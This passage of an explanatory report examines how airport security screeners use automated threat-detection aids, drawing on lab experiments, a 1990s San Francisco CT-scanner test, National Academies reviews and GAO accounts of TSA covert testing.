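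Screeners did much better than students, with or without the aid. The aid raised the students' d′ and hardly changed the screeners', although the difference between these two effects was just short of statistically significant (p = 0.06). The difference was clearer for locating weapons, where the aid helped students locate about 15 more of every 100, while the screeners' gain of about 4 could be due to chance.

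Both groups stopped more bags with the aid, as the paper's figures for response bias show, although its discussion section has this reversed. Some of the additional stops counted as correct even though the person had clicked on a harmless object instead of the weapon, as could happen in a miscue. Screeners with the aid stopped about 84% of the bags with a weapon but located the weapon in only 78%. That gap of six points compares with two points for screeners without the aid. At an airport, clicking on the wrong object would do no harm if a colleague then searched the whole bag.

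### Knowing the threats and using the aid

Screeners complied with more alarms than students did, and relied on the aid more when it gave no alarm. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that screeners judged the aid's reliability better, because they complied with 76% of alarms, close to the aid's reliability of 75%, and relied on the aid in 96% of cases without an alarm, when it was always correct.

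Skill at recognising weapons could produce the same figures. If people ignored the aid and performed like the unaided members of their own group, screeners would still comply with about 62% of alarms and students with about 41%, because screeners find more of the weapons in the marked bags. Reliance would be 94% for screeners and 89% for students. The gap in compliance would be 21 points, slightly more than the 18 points in the experiment, so the two groups may have treated the aid the same way.

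The match with the aid's reliability is also weak evidence, because a screener who recognised every weapon and never looked at the aid would have a compliance of 80% and a reliance of 100%.

The aid influenced both groups. Their compliance was 14 to 17 points higher than it would have been if they had ignored the alarms. They also seem to have accepted about a quarter of the false alarms, though this estimate is rough. If it is right, the screeners' experience did little to keep them from accepting false alarms on guns and knives.

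There is better evidence that students gained more from the aid than screeners did. Because the aid never missed a weapon, anyone could have improved by clearing every unmarked bag and judging the marked ones as they would have without help. With this rule, screeners would have reached a d′ of about 2.9 and students about 1.85. Students achieved roughly half of their possible gain, and screeners almost none. Three of the 15 screeners with an aid never switched it on, which explains part of the screeners' shortfall.

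However, nobody had told the participants that the aid was always right when it left a bag unmarked. At an airport, where an aid misses some bombs, a screener who cleared every unmarked bag would let those bombs through. The screeners' caution could be a sensible habit from work, even though it lowered their scores in this test.

Trust ratings did not differ reliably between students and screeners. Students who trusted the aid more also complied with it more (a correlation of 0.56), but trust and compliance were almost unrelated among screeners (−0.06). Chavaillaz and colleagues take this as a hint that students used the aid as a guide, while screeners used it to confirm what they already thought. But the correlations come from only 15 students and 12 screeners, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

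The groups also differed in age, with the screeners averaging about 46 years and the students 26. The greyscale images lacked the colours that screeners use at work to tell materials apart, so the test may have understated the screeners' advantage.

Experiments on students therefore probably exaggerate how much an aid helps professionals find guns and knives. They may better predict how much it helps with objects that professionals cannot recognise either. Hättenschwiler and colleagues, for instance, found that an aid helped experienced screeners detect bare explosives but not complete bombs.

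### Bombs in San Francisco

The clearest public figures from an American airport date from the 1990s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the CTX-5000 SP, a computed tomography scanner for checked baggage, and in 1995 it began a project to find out how the machine performed at airports. The National Academies' *Baseline Characteristics of Explosives-Detection Systems Based on X-ray-Computed Tomography* summarises an open test at San Francisco International Airport with a sample of 131. The test used homemade bombs to measure detection and ordinary passengers' bags to measure false alarms.

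The real rates are classified, so the summary gives them as percentages of two secret numbers, X and Y. X is the detection rate the FAA required for certification, and Y is the corresponding standard for false alarms.

| | Detection, as a percentage of X | False alarms, as a percentage of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Machine in certification tests | 106 | 90 |
| Machine at San Francisco | 102 | 150 |
| Machine and operator at San Francisco | 89 | 5 |

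A detection figure of 102 means the machine did slightly better than the standard, X. If X were 90% (an invented figure), the machine would have detected about 92% of the bombs, and the machine and operator together about 80%.

Comparing the last two rows cancels out the secret numbers. The operators kept 89 of every 102 true alarms, or 87%, and dismissed the other 13%. They dismissed about 97% of the false alarms. These figures measure the operators' decisions, because the machine had already marked the bags.

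The certification result also limits X. A machine cannot detect more than 100% of bombs, so if 106% of X is a possible detection rate, X is at most about 94%. The machine and operator together therefore detected at most about 84% of the bombs at San Francisco.

The San Francisco operators accepted 87% of true alarms and 3% of false ones, which gives a d′ of about 3 for their judgement of marked bags. The screeners who judged trays of electronics for Huegli and colleagues in 2022 accepted 58% and 13%, for a d′ of about 1.3. The San Francisco figure is probably too high because it combines careful decisions about test bags with quick decisions about ordinary ones. In an open test, operators presumably know they are being tested and take more care. They dismissed the false alarms during routine work with passengers' bags, when they had much less reason to suspect a bomb.

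Operators also reduced detection in blind tests at San Francisco and Atlanta, so the loss did not depend on their knowing they were being tested. The published summary omits the blind-test figures, which would be more useful than the others.

The test shows how differently a machine can perform with real luggage. Its false alarm rate was two-thirds higher at San Francisco than in the certification tests, while its detection was nearly the same. (The text describes the rate at the airport as up to 150% *higher* than the standard, but the table gives 150% *of* the standard, which is half as high again.)

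In the first of four open tests, operators took an average of 50 seconds to resolve an alarm, or 72 alarms an hour per person. The scanner could handle 245 bags an hour, so a single operator would fall behind if the scanner marked more than about 29% of them. The project found that frequent alarms and slow decisions together limited how many bags the whole system could process.

The comparison separates human from machine error unusually well, but only for bags the machine marked. It cannot show whether operators would have noticed a bomb the machine missed, or how well they would have done without the machine. The summary also does not give the number of operators, and two or three careless people could account for much of the loss. The FAA later installed more than 40 of these scanners, but the National Academies panel could not get data on how they performed in use.

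### False alarms without a breakdown

A later National Academies committee met in 2008 and 2009 to study false alarms from computed tomography scanners for checked baggage. The TSA told the committee that each percentage point of the false alarm rate cost the government millions of dollars a year, mostly in staff time.

The committee found that the overall rate combined two different groups of bags. In the first, the scanner had flagged a harmless item as an explosive or merged several items into one suspicious object. In the second, the scanner could not analyze the bag, for example because it contained something too dense for the X-rays or had entered the machine in a bad position. These bags went straight to the inspection room, so no screener had a chance to clear them by looking at the image.

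In an experiment, a false alarm is a mark on a harmless object that the participant can examine. Some of the false alarms that airports counted gave the screener nothing to examine, so they cannot be used to judge whether screeners trust the machine too much or too little.

The scanners recorded much of the necessary information, but nobody collected or analysed it comprehensively. The committee could not find out what share of bags fell into the second group. It could describe the causes of false alarms but not how many each produced, and it could not separate hardware faults from errors in the detection software.

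The committee also warned that frequent false alarms might make screeners less likely to recognise a real threat, because they come to expect harmless items. For this it cited two papers on rare targets in visual search. Neither title mentions alarms, and one is *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, so the warning is plausible but is not evidence from airports.

### Undercover tests

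Covert tests avoid one weakness of experiments because the screener does not expect a test. A tester poses as a passenger and tries to carry a gun or simulated bomb through the checkpoint, or hides one in a checked bag. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes how two TSA offices ran such tests.

The Inspection office looked for weaknesses anywhere in the system, including the equipment, the procedures and the officers. The Security Operations office tested only whether officers followed procedures. For each failure, its testers recorded which task had gone wrong, such as interpreting the X-ray image, and what they thought was the root cause.

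This is a useful start, but telling the screener's errors from the software's also requires a record of whether the software marked the item. Better detection software or better searching is needed if bombs get through unmarked, while letting the software decide automatically might be justified if screeners miss bombs it has marked.

In one set of 280 tests at larger airports, the Office of Inspection examined whether assembled explosive devices in carry-on bags could get through. For tests like these, its staff may record which make of machine was in use and whether the officer stopped the belt to look at the bag. Such records could help distinguish devices missed after a longer look at the image from those missed without stopping the belt. The government classifies the results, so outsiders cannot make this comparison.

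The covert tests were not always secret from the people being tested. In 2015, a contractor repeated tests that local TSA staff had been running, and officers performed worse on the contractor's versions. The TSA concluded that its earlier results had probably overstated officers' performance, partly because airports had trouble keeping the tests secret. In an earlier case, a message to TSA staff described a pair of testers and their methods. A senior official who had not approved the message tried to recall it within 14 minutes, according to Defense Daily.

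The TSA then began sending teams from headquarters to repeat the local tests. GAO compared the two sets of results, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. The results agreed well enough for checked baggage but not consistently for checkpoints. The difference might be because checkpoint officers sometimes recognised the testers, whereas the people who screen checked bags do not usually meet the passengers.

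The most widely repeated figure is that auditors smuggled bombs and guns through checkpoints in 95% of attempts in 2015. John Roth, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, said the tests examined "the system as a whole" and not separate parts of the checkpoint, according to techyes' *TSA screening ineffective homeland security report 2015* (2015), a repost and a weak source. Roth also told Congress that the TSA's own tests had shown similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

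The figure is poor evidence about baggage screeners and their aids. Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening* reports that the high failure rates in 2015 involved body scanners. The article covers another round of tests in 2017, which found weaknesses both in the equipment and in how officers worked. International Airport Review repeats an unnamed ABC News source's claim that about 80% of the attempts in the 2017 tests succeeded. The official report is classified, and the public accounts do not separate human failures from machine failures.

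### Alarms on a body scanner

A body scanner gives the officer much less to judge than a baggage scanner. Kudrick and Greene explain in *Human Factors Engineering at the Transportation Security Administration* that early scanners produced revealing images of passengers' bodies, which caused a public outcry. The newer software shows a generic, cartoon-like figure and highlights the places where it has detected something. An officer then pats down those areas.

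The body scanner's screen does not show what set off an alarm, so the officer has to use a pat-down to tell whether the alarm was false. If the software highlights nothing, the officer has no image to search for what it missed. As in alarm-only baggage screening, the scanner's misses go unnoticed unless something else reveals what the passenger is carrying.

An officer can still miss an item after a true alarm by searching the wrong place or pressing too lightly. To train officers, the TSA developed a mannequin with pressure sensors that records how thoroughly they cover an area and how hard they press. Kudrick and Speed report that 56 officers took part in the data collection but give no results. A covert test could separate scanner errors from officer errors by recording whether the scanner highlighted the hidden item before the pat-down. The public reports on the 2015 and 2017 tests do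 not include this breakdown.

The latest dispute appears to concern the scanners. In July 2025, the Department of Homeland Security began letting passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. Undercover auditors then tested the policy and concluded in a classified report that the scanners could not screen shoes effectively, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026). If that account is right, more attentive officers would not solve the problem, because nothing on the display would prompt them to check the shoes.

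The TSA was also slow to learn from the audit. The department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The inspector general issued the final report on 1 November 2025 and was still waiting for the required response in March 2026. In November 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin defended the shoes-on policy before a House committee and said the agency had never put travellers at risk (Price, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*).

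An audit of the TSA's purchase of computed tomography scanners for checkpoints covered only the equipment, so it offers no evidence on whether screeners compensate for the scanners' errors. HSToday reports that the Department of Homeland Security had allowed the TSA to install scanners that did not meet all of its main performance requirements, and had not assessed a detection upgrade before the TSA adopted it.

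### What experiments leave out

Participants in an experiment face no consequences for missing a bomb, but an American airport officer who misses one in a covert test is barred from that task until they complete extra training. This should make officers more willing to stop a bag they are unsure about, at least when they think it might be a test. No public study has measured how the retraining rule affects their response to an aid's alarms.

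Pressure from the queue should have the opposite effect. Kudrick and Greene describe the checkpoint as noisy and crowded, and say that screeners work fast at the X-ray screen and passengers do not always cooperate. They also think checked-luggage fees have led passengers to carry more on board, which makes the images more complex. Participants in experiments usually sit in a quiet room with no passengers waiting. Buser's field study linked a fast pace to a decline in detection over a session, but it did not examine how screeners used an aid.

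Colleagues can help or hinder screeners in ways that experiments cannot capture when everyone works alone. Officers at an American checkpoint rotate through six positions, from checking documents to searching bags, so the person at the X-ray screen may have just searched bags that a colleague stopped. This could teach officers which alarms tend to be false. Officers also warn each other about tests. GAO reports that Inspection tests several checkpoints at the same time because it has no reliable way to stop word from spreading once officers at one checkpoint learn of a test.

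Real bags may also contain several prohibited items, most of them harmless. The TSA wanted to know whether an officer who has found a water bottle becomes less likely to find a weapon in the same bag. In 2015, Kudrick and Speed listed this as a question for future research, along with whether the boxes that software draws "assist or distract" the officer. The TSA was already using such boxes at the time.

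Feedback is easier to give in an experiment than at work, but officers do get some after covert tests, when they and their supervisors meet the testers to go over what went right or wrong. The TSA has also tried a training system that tracks officers' eyes as they search X-ray images and gives them immediate feedback. A trial of the system involved 115 officers and included four and a half hours of training over five days, with tests before and after. Kudrick and Speed describe the trial's design but not its results.

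Attackers can choose threats that are hard to detect, while experimenters usually choose bombs and hiding places that give a fair test. The 2022 experiment with bombs in electronics was more realistic than most in this respect. The TSA tightened its screening in March 2017 after intelligence agencies confirmed that terrorist groups could hide explosives in laptops. Inspection used such intelligence in its covert tests, while Security Operations relied mainly on its staff's professional judgement. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 possible attacks through the faster lanes for trusted passengers, but only one of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations tested in fiscal year 2017 used such a lane.

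Even a realistic covert test does not simulate an attacker who has learned which explosives the aid fails to mark. The screener would have to find such a bomb unaided, perhaps after months in which every bag the aid left unmarked had seemed safe.

Secrecy makes such an attack harder, but it also makes the aid harder for screeners to judge. Huegli and colleagues told their participants the aid's hit and false alarm rates. But the American government classifies these rates for its certified machines, and screeners who don't know them have to rely on experience, which can teach them roughly how often alarms are false but very little about misses.

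The 2019 experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues came closer to this situation, because participants did not know how often the aid failed or that it never missed a weapon. Screeners still stopped about 4% of the harmless bags it left unmarked, and students about 12%. The experiment cannot show how much of this caution came from uncertainty about the aid, because no group knew the true rates. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest testing what happens when people learn the aid's reliability beforehand. The most useful test for airports would compare how many of the bombs the aid fails to mark are found by screeners who know its miss rate and by screeners who don't.
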